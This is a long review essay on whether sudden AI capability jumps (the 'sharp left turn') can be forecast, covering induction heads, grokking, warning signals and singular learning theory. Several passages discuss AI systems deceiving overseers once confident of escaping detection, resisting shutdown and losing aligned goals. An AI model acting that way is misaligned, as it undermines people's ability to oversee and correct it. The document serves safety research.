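Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defended the post's main idea. If the probability of a right answer and the score improve on the same questions, he thought the most likely explanation was that one gradual process underlies both. To predict where the score will jump, a forecaster would also need to know what counts as success, how long the answers are, and how much the model's probabilities vary. He agreed that nobody had yet shown that such a forecast would work, and proposed testing it by asking someone to predict large models' scores after seeing only the small models' scores. He expected the predictions to succeed.

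Perez and Nanda then narrowed their claim, as they now thought one could predict whether a turn towards deception would occur, but not exactly when. This is a retreat from the strongest kind of warning in Lenton's ranking to a weaker one. A developer can still benefit from knowing that a dangerous behaviour is becoming more likely, but can't tell from that which model to stop at.

Another commenter raised a problem with even the narrower claim. Larger models give coherent answers of every kind more often, so the probability of a coherent deceptive answer will tend to rise whether or not the model is becoming more deceptive. Forecasters should therefore track deceptive answers as a share of coherent ones. In the example above, that share would stay at 1 per cent if coherent answers of any sort went from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 to one in 100.

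Later work partly vindicates Christiano. Snell and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues ran tests much like the one he described and made accurate forecasts, though neither group used the log-likelihood of answers, and the forecasts covered ordinary benchmarks and agent tasks. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse, and that averaging the loss over all tokens hides useful information. The narrower claim relies only on the direction of a trend in small models, and even the direction may be wrong.

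The hardest objection is that the turn might not show up in any particular behaviour beforehand. One commenter imagined measuring the probability that a chimpanzee would invent algebra, which would be practically zero even though chimpanzees are close relatives of humans. Christiano replied to such worries that when a capability surprises people, it will usually turn out that they didn't know what to measure. That is probably right, but developers need to know what to measure in advance.

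### Pope's account of human evolution

Soares's example, the rise of human abilities above those of other apes, is the only sharp left turn that anyone can cite. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this rise had a specific cause that AI development lacks.

Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost all of what they learn disappears when they die. Only genes carry over, and they change very slowly. Human culture removed this bottleneck by letting each generation pass on some of its knowledge. Pope roughly estimates that a brain making two learning updates per second over a 20-year generation makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that evolution makes one. By the same estimate, even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

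On this account, human brains improved continuously with size and efficiency, and the leap came when people's learning began to accumulate. AI companies put most of their computation into a few large models. They don't train a model for billions of steps and then discard nearly everything it learned to make one small change to the design, so they couldn't get a similar leap by keeping learning that they now waste. Each new model starts from scratch, but building on earlier models would change little. If each model uses ten times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11 per cent as much as the latest.

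Pope concludes that once we understand why the human turn happened, and know that the cause is absent in AI, we shouldn't cite evolution in forecasts of AI progress. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) calls this quite a leap. Fully explaining one event in human history doesn't make evolution irrelevant to every other question, and the same standard would rule out most arguments from historical comparison. Mowshowitz is right about the general rule, but Pope's explanation still weakens the case for suddenness considerably, because that case depends on this one event.

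An earlier discussion, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, raises a related question. Evolution wasn't selecting for civilization, so it may have missed a simple change that would have allowed one. AI developers are looking for such changes. If they find weak versions early, progress will be more continuous than it was for humans. Christiano expected this, while the person who posed the question leaned slightly the other way.

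Pope thinks rapid progress could still come from AI systems doing AI research or seeking out new data to train on. He expects both processes to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study in advance, and he expects alignment to survive them. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent technical advances, and predicts that none of the advances would interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques, though techniques that depend on a model's internal structure might need replacing. Anyone can test this by applying the advances and checking whether the techniques still work. But the advances are all modest improvements to the same kind of model, so good results would be weak evidence that alignment would survive in a system that starts to invent things its developers never considered. Pope considers data-seeking the riskier process because a model gets most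 of its values from its training data.

### Byrnes on autonomous learning

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but expects a sharp left turn for a different reason. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data or larger brains. Humanity has done the same on a larger scale, going from stone tools to nuclear weapons in 100,000 years with much the same brains.

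Byrnes says this takes three things: producing new ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit. He thinks Pope's account of culture covers how people transmit ideas but neglects how they select and build on them. An AI system can learn mathematics by itself if a computer program checks its proofs. Philosophy, business and military strategy have no such checker, so people rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is coherent. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* makes a similar point about freedom to direct one's own learning, asking whether someone would learn as much from a week of reading randomly chosen AI papers at exactly one second per word as from a week of reading and thinking as they pleased.

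For Byrnes, the sharp left turn is the change from systems that can't learn in this open-ended way to systems that can. When he wrote, he thought publicly available models did not have the full combination to any significant degree. For instance, they could detect an error within one conversation but could not permanently correct their stored knowledge.

Discernment might work as a control parameter, which Byrnes doesn't discuss. Suppose that 10 per cent of a system's new ideas are good and it accepts 90 per cent of those. It also accepts some fraction f of the bad ones, and each bad idea it keeps does as much damage as a good one does good. Then for every hundred ideas, its knowledge grows by

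9 − 90f.

At f = 0.2 the system loses 9 units and gradually fills with nonsense. At f = 0.1 it neither gains nor loses, and at f = 0.05 it gains 4.5. A steady improvement in discernment moves the system from decay to growth, just as a small change in k did for Fermi's pile. Growth is slow near the threshold, though. Developers could look for the threshold by running a system for longer and longer without outside help and checking whether it keeps improving.

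Byrnes's defence of the sharp left turn, the most developed recent one, doesn't require the turn to be especially sudden. He thinks it possible that a single training run with a better method could complete the turn, but he would bet on something more gradual, perhaps taking a couple of years, and he expects people to waste that time. In the comments, a reader objected that capabilities grow slowly with computation, citing Toby Ord's estimate that the computation required rises as the twentieth power of accuracy. On that estimate, a 10 per cent gain in accuracy takes nearly seven times the computation. Byrnes answered that the turn "doesn't have to happen overnight", and that autonomous learning is a separate kind of improvement from scaling.

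His case that alignment could fail depends on novelty. He imagines a designer, Ev, who gives early humans a taste for sweet food because it helps them survive and reproduce. The taste works as she planned in prehistoric Africa, but 5,000 generations later humans have invented ice cream and video games, and their drives lead to behaviour she hadn't foreseen. He argues that an AI that keeps inventing new options would also behave in ways its designers hadn't foreseen.

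Byrnes contrasts this with an argument by Beren Millidge and Pope that alignment may generalize further than capabilities, because it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. A person can firmly oppose making a plague without knowing how to make one, and a system could learn that preference long before it had the skill. Developers can also supervise their systems, which Ev did not do. Byrnes takes these points seriously but remains mostly pessimistic, because he doubts that supervision will keep up with a system that learns by itself. Whether such a system's good motives would last is a central question that he regards as unsettled.

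### If the turn is smooth

Several of Soares's premises don't depend on how quickly AI becomes capable. A system's goals can vary independently of its capabilities, and it can have reasons to resist shutdown, whether it became capable over a weekend or over ten years. The conclusion that alignment fails by default depends much more on these premises than on a sudden jump in capability.

A gradual turn does help with claim 3, because developers get more chances to notice a failure and correct it. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, techniques that work on one will probably work on the next. But if alignment has a 95 per cent chance of carrying over from each generation to the next, it has only a 60 per cent chance of lasting through ten such steps. Fixing failures between generations would improve those odds, provided that developers can see the failures, which Soares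 doubts.

The order in which skills arrive may matter more than the speed. In a sequel to their post, Krakovna and her colleagues consider a plan in which developers first produce a system with good goals and then rely on it to preserve those goals through the turn. The plan works only if the system can reflect on its goals before it becomes a powerful planner. If both abilities arrive together, as claim 1a implies, the plan fails even if they arrive slowly. A commenter on the sequel pointed out that the system might also keep its goals perfectly when those goals were never what people wanted, and that this would become apparent only when the system was capable enough to pursue them in new ways.

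Gradual progress can also cause a sudden change in behaviour. Yudkowsky has pointed out that a system's incentives change abruptly when it becomes confident of escaping detection. Suppose a system with bad goals would gain 1 unit from a successful deception and lose 19 if caught. Deception benefits it on average only if the chance of success is above 95 per cent. As its skill rises smoothly from 90 to 96 per cent, it goes from never deceiving anyone to doing so at every opportunity. Observers could not predict this change from its record of good behaviour, although they might from a direct test of its ability to evade detection.

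In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize a boundary that exists even if capabilities grow smoothly. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to defeat humanity, but their methods have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Practice is still more useful when the two systems are similar.

### What physics could not add

Even if the turn were as abrupt as freezing, physics would not support the claims about goals. An attractor, for example, is a state that a system approaches from many starting points. We can predict from an attractor where the system will end up, but not how quickly it will get there or whether anyone can watch it happen.

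The magnet also has something like Soares's free parameter. Its spins can align up or down, and a weak field during slow cooling determines which. If goals worked this way, a little alignment training before the turn would determine the outcome, which is the opposite of Soares's prediction. There is no particular reason to think goals work this way, but a phase transition is compatible with either result.

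An abrupt change in one property also doesn't imply that another will fail to carry over. When seawater freezes slowly, the ice leaves most of the salt behind, while the water molecules stay the same. Predicting this requires knowing how salt fits into ice, not just that freezing is sudden. Supporting claim 2 would similarly require knowing how a system's goals depend on the way it thinks.

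## Induction heads and grokking: abrupt changes during training

Nobody has yet observed a sharp left turn, but researchers have often seen small networks change abruptly during training. People usually cite two of these changes as evidence that networks undergo phase transitions. In one, a language model becomes able to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. In the other, called grokking, a network memorizes its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. Both happen within a single training run rather than between one model size and the next.

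### How an induction head completes a sequence

Suppose a text mentions someone called Zorvat Pell, and the word "Zorvat" appears again two pages later. A language model can predict "Pell" next even if the name never appeared in its training data. It does this with two attention heads in different layers (assuming each word is one token). In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the next position, so the position of "Pell" also records that "Zorvat" came before it. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Zorvat" uses this information to locate "Pell" and raises its probability. Baherwani and colleagues saw heads like these form when Pythia models learned to repeat a string of numbers.

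Most discussion of induction heads goes back to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which found that the heads form abruptly, early in training, in models of every size tested that had at least two layers. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) says this happened between 1 and 3 billion training tokens in the 2022 study. Olsson and colleagues checked that no scheduled change in the learning rate or other training settings coincided with the shift, and they saw the same shift when they trained small models on different text. When they tested a model on the opening of a Harry Potter book, it was worse after the shift at predicting a word if the word before it had earlier been followed by something else, as one would expect if the model had started copying.

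They argued that induction heads are mainly responsible for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. That claim has not held up entirely. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt later found that models rely on different heads when a prompt contains worked examples. The evidence that induction heads perform copying is much stronger. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a small model on a copying task until it was 99.99 per cent accurate. When they cut the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output, accuracy fell by only 0.01 points, so the second-layer induction heads were producing the answers. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had contributed directly, which suggests that the model changed its method.

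In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) measured how abrupt the change is by giving public copies of the Pythia models a random sequence twice. After 1.07 billion training tokens, the models predicted the second copy hardly better than the first. At the next available checkpoint, around 2.1 billion tokens, they typically gave the right token about 16,000 times as much probability in the second copy as in the first. However, the amount of training had doubled between the two checkpoints, and the public record doesn't show what happened in between. The ability can also fade, as in the smallest Pythia model, which had partly lost its induction head by 67 billion tokens.

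A graph comparing finished models of different sizes would show no such jump, because nearly every language model with two or more layers forms induction heads early in training. A company that tested each new model only after training would never see the ability appear.

### Grokking in modular addition

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered the second kind of change while training small networks on problems generated by simple rules. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 gives 37, and there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network on 30 per cent of these sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right and nearly all the others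 wrong. Then, after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training sums), its accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to almost 100 per cent.

Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart and found that it adds numbers by rotating them around a circle. It represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines them using the school identity

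cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. From these it can give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum. With one value of k, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one, a very narrow margin. The network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

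Knowing this, the researchers could look for the circuit in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did if it kept only the five key frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training sums without them. Both measures changed well before the test results did:

| Epochs | Inside the network | Accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | It memorizes the training sums | Low |
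| 1,400–9,400 | The rotation circuit grows and gradually takes over the training sums | Low |
| 9,400–14,000 | The memorized answers disappear | Rises to nearly 100% |

Weight decay, a setting that constantly shrinks the network's parameters, seems to drive this. The circuit computes all the sums with smaller parameters than memorization needs, so the network can lose the memorized answers once the circuit works. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks never grokked.

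A simplified calculation shows why accuracy can jump after the circuit has formed. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer an advantage of 4 units, while leftover memorization adds random noise of 4 units to every answer's score. The right answer then outscores all 112 wrong ones only about 8 per cent of the time. If the noise falls to 1 unit and the circuit stays the same, it does so about 90 per cent of the time.

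This is good evidence that an abrupt change in behaviour can follow a long, measurable build-up inside the network, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have used the build-up as a warning. The measures depend on the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by examining the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen.

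Grokking may be less common, or less striking, outside such puzzles. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was usually weaker and the training set-up slightly unusual. The long delay also depends on having too few training examples. When Nanda and colleagues used enough examples, training and test performance improved together, though still sharply.

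### Grokking as a first-order transition

In physics, a phase transition is a property of a system in equilibrium, and a network in the middle of training is not in equilibrium. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) therefore remove training time from the problem. They assume a very wide network with two layers of adjustable weights, add random noise to every training step, and train until the statistics of the weights stop changing. The control parameters are the number of examples, the amount of noise and the width of the network.

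In one of their two tasks, the network has to reproduce a hidden formula,

y = z − 0.3(z³ − 3z),

where z is a particular weighted sum of the inputs. The order parameter Φ measures how closely one neuron's weights match that weighted sum. The researchers calculate how probable each value of Φ is in the trained network, and minus the logarithm of that probability plays the part of the free energy. With little data or a lot of noise, its lowest valley is at Φ = 0, where the neuron has picked up nothing about the cubic part of the formula. As the data increase or the noise falls, valleys near Φ = +1 and −1 sink until they are level with the old one. This is the same arrangement as in an ordinary first-order transition.

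They can also calculate where it happens. The transition depends on the combination

u = n²s/(σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of examples, σ² the noise, d the number of inputs, N the number of neurons and s a setting for the size of the output weights. The valleys are level at u ≈ 30.2. With the values used in the experiments (n = 3,000, d = 150, N = 700 and s = 8/700), this gives σ² ≈ 0.18. When Rubin and colleagues trained groups of 200 networks, they saw the change at about that noise level, and it got sharper as they scaled up the networks and the data together. Few claims of a phase transition in machine learning pass that test. The formula also allows predictions for other settings. For example, doubling the noise should double the number of examples needed.

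Although individual neurons go through a first-order transition, the network's overall error doesn't jump. This is because, when the valleys are level, some neurons are in the old one and some in the new ones, much as droplets and vapour coexist in a sealed container of water. In the modular-addition version, this mixture begins at σ² ≈ 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the error falls fairly gradually in between, by 30 per cent.

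The theory leaves out the delay that makes grokking surprising. To make the equations solvable, Rubin and colleagues replace sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test performance. They acknowledge this, and show in an appendix that the changes inside the network also occur with limited data, when training and test performance do differ. For modular addition, they use every possible addition problem as training data and choose a form of weight decay partly for mathematical convenience.

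An equilibrium theory also can't predict when during training a network will grok, just as the freezing point of water doesn't tell us how long a supercooled tube will stay liquid. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe the result as a transition that occurs as regularization or training time increases, but training time is not one of the theory's control parameters. To predict the timing, a theory must explain how the network leaves its old state. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that noise pushes the network out, much as a chance fluctuation starts a crystal in supercooled water. If so, the timing will be partly random.

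A different theory, which Barez and colleagues describe, led to a successful prediction without drawing on physics. Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the memorizing and generalizing circuits compete, and that the generalizing one takes over when there are so many examples that memorizing them all is less efficient than generalizing. This implies that a network that has grokked should go back to memorizing if training continues on a much smaller set of examples, which they confirmed in experiments.

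### Timing induction heads from the training settings

For induction heads, a good forecast of the timing needs only two numbers that a developer chooses before training. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different batch sizes (the number of passages of text used in each update of the network) and context lengths (the number of tokens in each passage). They took the start of the steep rise in the induction score as the moment of emergence and fitted

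updates = 575,000/(B^0.369 C^0.616),

where B is the batch size and C the context length. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed by about 23 per cent, and doubling the context length reduces it by about 35 per cent. The model's size made no detectable difference. The fit covers 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and batches that contained between about 500 and 2 million tokens.

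The correlation between predicted and observed training tokens was 0.986. This is a little flattering, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, so the same two settings appear on both sides of the comparison. When the researchers fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and predicted the rest, it explained mostly 80 to 90 per cent of the variation in the number of updates. They also repeated six configurations with three random seeds each, which allows a more concrete check:

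| Batch size | Context length | Updates predicted | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 |

The largest error is about 50 per cent, while runs that differed only in their seed typically varied by a few per cent and at most by about 16. For Pythia's settings, the formula gives about 410 updates, or 0.85 billion tokens. Howe found no sign of induction in those models at 1.07 billion tokens, so the change came at least 25 per cent later than predicted. The forecast is still useful, because a developer would know to start watching for the change several hundred million tokens into a run.

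The formula doesn't determine whether the heads will form at all. That depends on how repetitive the text is. Aoyama and colleagues varied two quantities in partly artificial text: the frequency f with which a token turns up again in the same passage, and the reliability r with which the same token follows it as before. The boundary between models with and without induction heads was roughly

r = 0.156 f^(−0.378).

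If one token in ten is a repeat, the next token has to repeat too about 37 per cent of the time, rising to about 89 per cent if only one token in a hundred is a repeat. In natural text, more repetition made the induction score rise more steeply but had no clear effect on when the rise began.

Aoyama and colleagues use "phase transition" loosely, for any abrupt change in a measurement. Their formula is more a summary of measurements than a theory of why the change happens. It works because they could observe the same change in dozens of models. They don't know whether it holds for models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

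### An alarm based on an earlier circuit

The formula gives the same prediction for every run with the same settings, so it can't identify which runs will change early or late. Howe tried to identify them by watching for the previous-token head, which an induction head needs before it can work. He trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. He treated a previous-token score of 0.10 in a first-layer head as the warning sign. He counted the ability as present when the network gave the correct next token about seven times as much probability in repeated text as in new text.

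The alarms went off in almost exactly the order in which the networks acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. They preceded the ability by a median of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the time taken to acquire it. An alarm based on training loss had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected a change already in progress.

The networks changed between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing the midpoint would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. The alarm narrowed this to about 150 steps either side of the forecast. After calibration on half the runs, the forecast range contained the change in all 15 of the others. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new networks. The range contained the change in 10 out of 10 networks when he made them wider and repetition rarer, and in 9 out of 10 when he replaced the language with another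 of the same kind.

These times also help show whether the change resembles the freezing of supercooled water, which starts with a random event called nucleation. If the induction head appeared through a random event with a constant chance per step, a median wait of 975 steps would imply that the shortest wait among 30 runs was around 50 steps and the longest over 5,000. The actual waits ranged from 825 to 1,125 steps. At least in these networks, once the previous-token head has formed, the rest of the change looks much more like steady construction than nucleation.

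To count false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not develop induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. Boettiger and Hastings's work on ecological collapses shows why this matters: studying only cases in which an event occurred can't establish how often the signal appears without the event. There were no false alarms in the original language. Howe then designed a language to provoke them, in which knowing the previous token is useful in itself. The previous-token head formed in all ten networks that could not develop induction, and all ten produced false alarms.

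He fixed the rule by also requiring a simultaneous small improvement on repeated text. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the ten trap runs, and in ten unblocked runs it ranked the times perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. For false alarms, zero in ten runs is consistent with a true rate as high as 26 per cent.

Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the time between the alarm and the ability, so a fixed forecast of 975 steps after the alarm would have failed. Howe found that across 80 runs the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction, about 84 per cent, of the time the ability took to appear. He therefore proposed multiplying the time of the alarm by 1.19, with a range of 1.11 to 1.36, and this range covered all five runs of a further test. But an alarm at step 5,500 gives a forecast of step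 6,545 with a range of 6,105 to 7,480, which isn't much narrower than the spread of the original 30 runs.

Howe's paper is a single-author preprint. He used one consumer graphics card and kept his advance predictions in his own public code repository instead of registering them with a third party. The work covers one ability in small networks. In larger public models, the Pythia family and two generations of OLMo, the previous-token head is also present before the ability, but the checkpoints are too far apart to test the timing. Howe reports his failures in unusual detail, which makes his successes easier to believe. Even so, other researchers should repeat them before anyone builds a safety system on them.

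### A warning signal without a known circuit

A more general method would detect a change without anyone having to specify the circuit. Researchers have proposed many such signs for grokking, and *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) cites work on loss-landscape geometry, spectral entropy and the synchronization of circuits, among others. Singular learning theory provides another. In 2026, Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer proposed one that is simple to calculate and takes particularly little compute, though they describe it in terms from quantum physics.

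Hennick and Corlouer compute a warning signal from the network's loss on a set of test examples, recorded at regular intervals during training. Over a sliding window of training, they calculate the covariance matrix of these losses, which shows how strongly the losses on each pair of examples rise and fall together. Each eigenvalue of this matrix gives the size of the fluctuations along one independent pattern of movement. If the losses fluctuate separately, the eigenvalues are similar, but if many of them move together, one eigenvalue becomes much larger than the rest. The warning signal is the variance of the eigenvalues, which they call the spectral heat capacity.

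In the simplest case, n examples all have losses with variance v and every pair has correlation ρ. The signal is then

(n − 1)ρ²v².

If the correlation rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the signal grows 25-fold. The idea is that a new ability helps with many examples at once, so their losses should begin to move together before the ability is good enough to raise test scores.

Hennick and Corlouer tested the signal on deep linear networks (whose layers only multiply and add), grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a language model behave badly much more widely. The signal rose before the known change in all four settings. That is a wide range for such a simple measure, but as Howe points out, they reported no lead times, no false-alarm rate and no comparison with simpler signals. Hennick and Corlouer knew in each case that a change was coming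 and roughly where, so we can't tell from these tests how often the signal would rise when no abrupt change was coming.

Gradual learning is an obvious source of such false alarms, because it also makes losses move together. Suppose the loss on every example falls steadily by an amount D during the window, with independent noise of standard deviation s on top. The correlation between any two examples is then

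ρ = D²/(D² + 12s²).

When D is three and a half times s, this is already about 0.5, even though nothing abrupt has happened. One could subtract the steady trend first, but some correlation would remain if the curve bends slowly. The signal also depends on the overall size of the fluctuations, so it would grow sixteenfold if a change in the learning rate doubled them all.

Howe's results with his own spectral measure are a reason for caution. The measure needed no labelled examples and at first seemed to predict grokking 34,200 steps ahead. In a confirmation test planned in advance, it gave false alarms on networks that could not grok, and it turned out to be responding largely to his interventions in the training. A simpler predictor, the overall size of the parameters, worked on ordinary runs but gave no advance warning when he held that size fixed.

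### Knowing which circuit to watch

Even the spectral signal depends on prior knowledge, because the test examples have to include some that the new ability affects. If they were all ordinary news articles, the signal might not appear as a model learned to write malicious code. Aoyama and colleagues' formula needs neither examples nor access to the network's internals, but they had to know what an induction head was before they could record when 35 models acquired one. Large developers could not collect such a record for an ability that appears only in their most expensive runs.

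An alarm like Howe's requires the most specific knowledge, namely which circuit has to form first, what else might cause it to form, and how long after that the ability usually appears. He recommends that laboratories deliberately train blocked networks to measure false alarms, which should be possible with small models. But he acknowledges that most of the capabilities people worry about have no known precursor.

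So far, researchers have found such circuits mainly by studying networks that already had the ability. With this approach, some model has to acquire a dangerous ability before anyone knows what to watch for in the next one. That model could be a small one, fine-tuned for the purpose and closely controlled, if larger models use the same circuit. Induction heads are a hopeful precedent because they work in much the same way in a two-layer network and in models with billions of parameters, but copying a repeated word is about the simplest thing a language model learns to do.

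## Singular learning theory and the search for dangerous transitions

An alarm like Howe's is useful only to someone who already knows which circuit to watch. Researchers in developmental interpretability, a programme that took shape in 2023, try to find changes in a network's internal structure during training without knowing in advance what those changes will be. Their main tool comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with redundant parameters.

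The programme's founders justified it with a version of the no-warning argument. They wrote that "most of the risk is contained in sudden, undesired changes to values or capabilities" during training, and in sudden changes to a finished model's behaviour. The sharp left turn was one of their examples. When a reader asked why dangerous capabilities should arrive in discrete transitions, they replied that not all of them need to. They thought the ones that do are more dangerous because nobody can anticipate them, so research should start with them.

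That is a sensible way to pick a research topic, but it doesn't show that most of the risk lies in sudden changes. Singular learning theory is also in tension with the argument, because where the theory fully applies, researchers can calculate a transition before it happens.

### Accuracy against complexity

Watanabe's theory describes a Bayesian learner, which gives every setting of a network's parameters a probability instead of choosing one. With each new example, settings that predict badly lose probability to settings that predict well. After n examples, the probability of a setting is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(−nL), where L is its average loss on those examples.

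Now take a region of similar settings whose best loss is L. Settings that are worse than the best by much more than 1/n have lost nearly all their probability, so the region's total is roughly e^(−nL) times the volume of settings within 1/n of the best. The volume within a small tolerance ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ depends on the shape of the loss around the best setting. With ε = 1/n, the total is e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is the free energy:

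F = nL + λ log n.

The logarithm is natural, and the formula leaves out smaller terms. The learner puts most of its probability on the region with the lowest F. Loss corresponds to energy in the magnet, and adding examples has the same effect as cooling.

The number λ measures effective complexity. If the loss rises as u² when a parameter moves by u from its best value, the values that keep the loss within ε of its minimum lie within a distance √ε, so that parameter adds 1/2 to λ. If the loss rises only as u⁴, the parameter adds 1/4, and a parameter with no effect adds nothing. In a textbook statistical model, where the data determine every parameter, λ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks usually have a lower λ because many of their parameters can change together without affecting the output. If the loss depends on two parameters only through (u + v)², raising one and lowering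 the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

### When the more complex solution takes over

Suppose a network can solve a task in two ways. The complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than the simple one, but its λ is higher by 5. Their free energies are equal when

0.01n = 5 log n,

which gives n ≈ 4,170. With fewer examples the simple solution wins, and with more the complex one does. The ratio of their probabilities is e to the power of the difference in free energy:

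| Examples | Free energy of the simple solution minus that of the complex one | Probability of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | −10.0 | 0.004% |
| 3,500 | −5.8 | 0.3% |
| 4,000 | −1.5 | 19% |
| 4,170 | 0 | 50% |
| 4,500 | 2.9 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 7.4 | 99.9% |

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove a theorem that lets the trade-off also be understood in terms of description length. The term λ log n is roughly the message length needed to describe a solution precisely enough to be useful. At 4,170 examples, the complex solution takes about 60 more bits to describe than the simple one but saves about 60 bits in describing the data.

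The number of examples is a clear control parameter for this change, and the probability of the complex solution can serve as the order parameter. The change also sharpens as a phase transition should. If both differences were ten times as large, the crossing would still come at 4,170 examples, but the probability would rise from 5 to 95 per cent within about 67 examples instead of 670. The change resembles a first-order transition because both solutions exist on either side of the crossing and only their ranking changes.

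Calculating the crossing, however, requires knowing the loss and the λ of a solution that the learner hasn't yet adopted, and nobody has a list of the solutions a large language model could adopt.

### Pentagons and hexagons

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the formula on a network small enough for them to work out its main solutions. The network receives six numbers, only one of which is above zero at a time, compresses them into two, and is trained to reconstruct the original six. It represents inputs as arrows in a plane, and in its solutions the tips of the arrows form regular polygons. A hexagon includes all six inputs, while a pentagon leaves one out.

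The hexagon has the lower loss, 0.048 against 0.069. But its sixth arrow and offset fix three more parameters, so λ rises from 7 to 8.5. Chen and colleagues used these figures, and an estimate of the constant that the simple formula omits, to calculate that a Bayesian learner should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at 601 examples. Without the constant, the answer would be about 445. They then sampled the learner's probabilities by computer, using ten datasets for each number of examples, and saw the switch between 600 and 700.

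This is a success for the theory, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single setting of the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. When Chen and colleagues trained the same network this way on 1,000 examples, starting near a square, most of the 30 runs never jumped. The others stayed on a plateau before jumping to a better arrangement, in some cases from a square to a pentagon. None went from a pentagon to a hexagon, although at that sample size the formula gives the hexagon about 1,700 times the probability of the pentagon.

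A Bayesian learner in equilibrium compares all solutions at once, whereas gradient descent has to move from one to another and may meet a barrier on the way. Also, the number of examples, which is the formula's control parameter, stayed at 1,000 throughout each run, so an increase in it can't have caused the jumps. Language models are usually trained on each passage of text only once, so the number of examples increases with training time. This brings their training closer to the Bayesian case, but the network still has to cross any barriers.

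Chen and colleagues suggest a looser connection, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. They propose that whenever training jumps from one solution to another, a Bayesian learner would switch between the same two solutions at some number of examples. Their analysis supports this for all but two of the kinds of jump they saw, and was inconclusive for those two. If the hypothesis holds more widely, researchers could use it to predict which jumps to expect, but not when. Even in the enthusiastic introduction *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, the author's biggest doubt about the theory is what Bayesian inference has to do with gradient descent.

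### Measuring complexity during training

Nobody can calculate λ for a realistic network, so researchers estimate a local version, called the local learning coefficient, around the current parameters. The usual method, which Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts at the trained parameters and takes many small steps. Each step combines a downhill move on the loss with random noise and a pull back towards the start. The estimate is the average rise in loss over these steps, multiplied by a factor that represents how heavily the loss is weighted relative to the noise.

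This works because steepness cancels out. If the loss rises as μu²/2 in some direction and the factor is a, the average rise caused by the noise settles at 1/(2a) for any μ, because the parameters wander less in steeper directions. Multiplying by a gives 1/2, the correct contribution to λ from each direction that the data determine.

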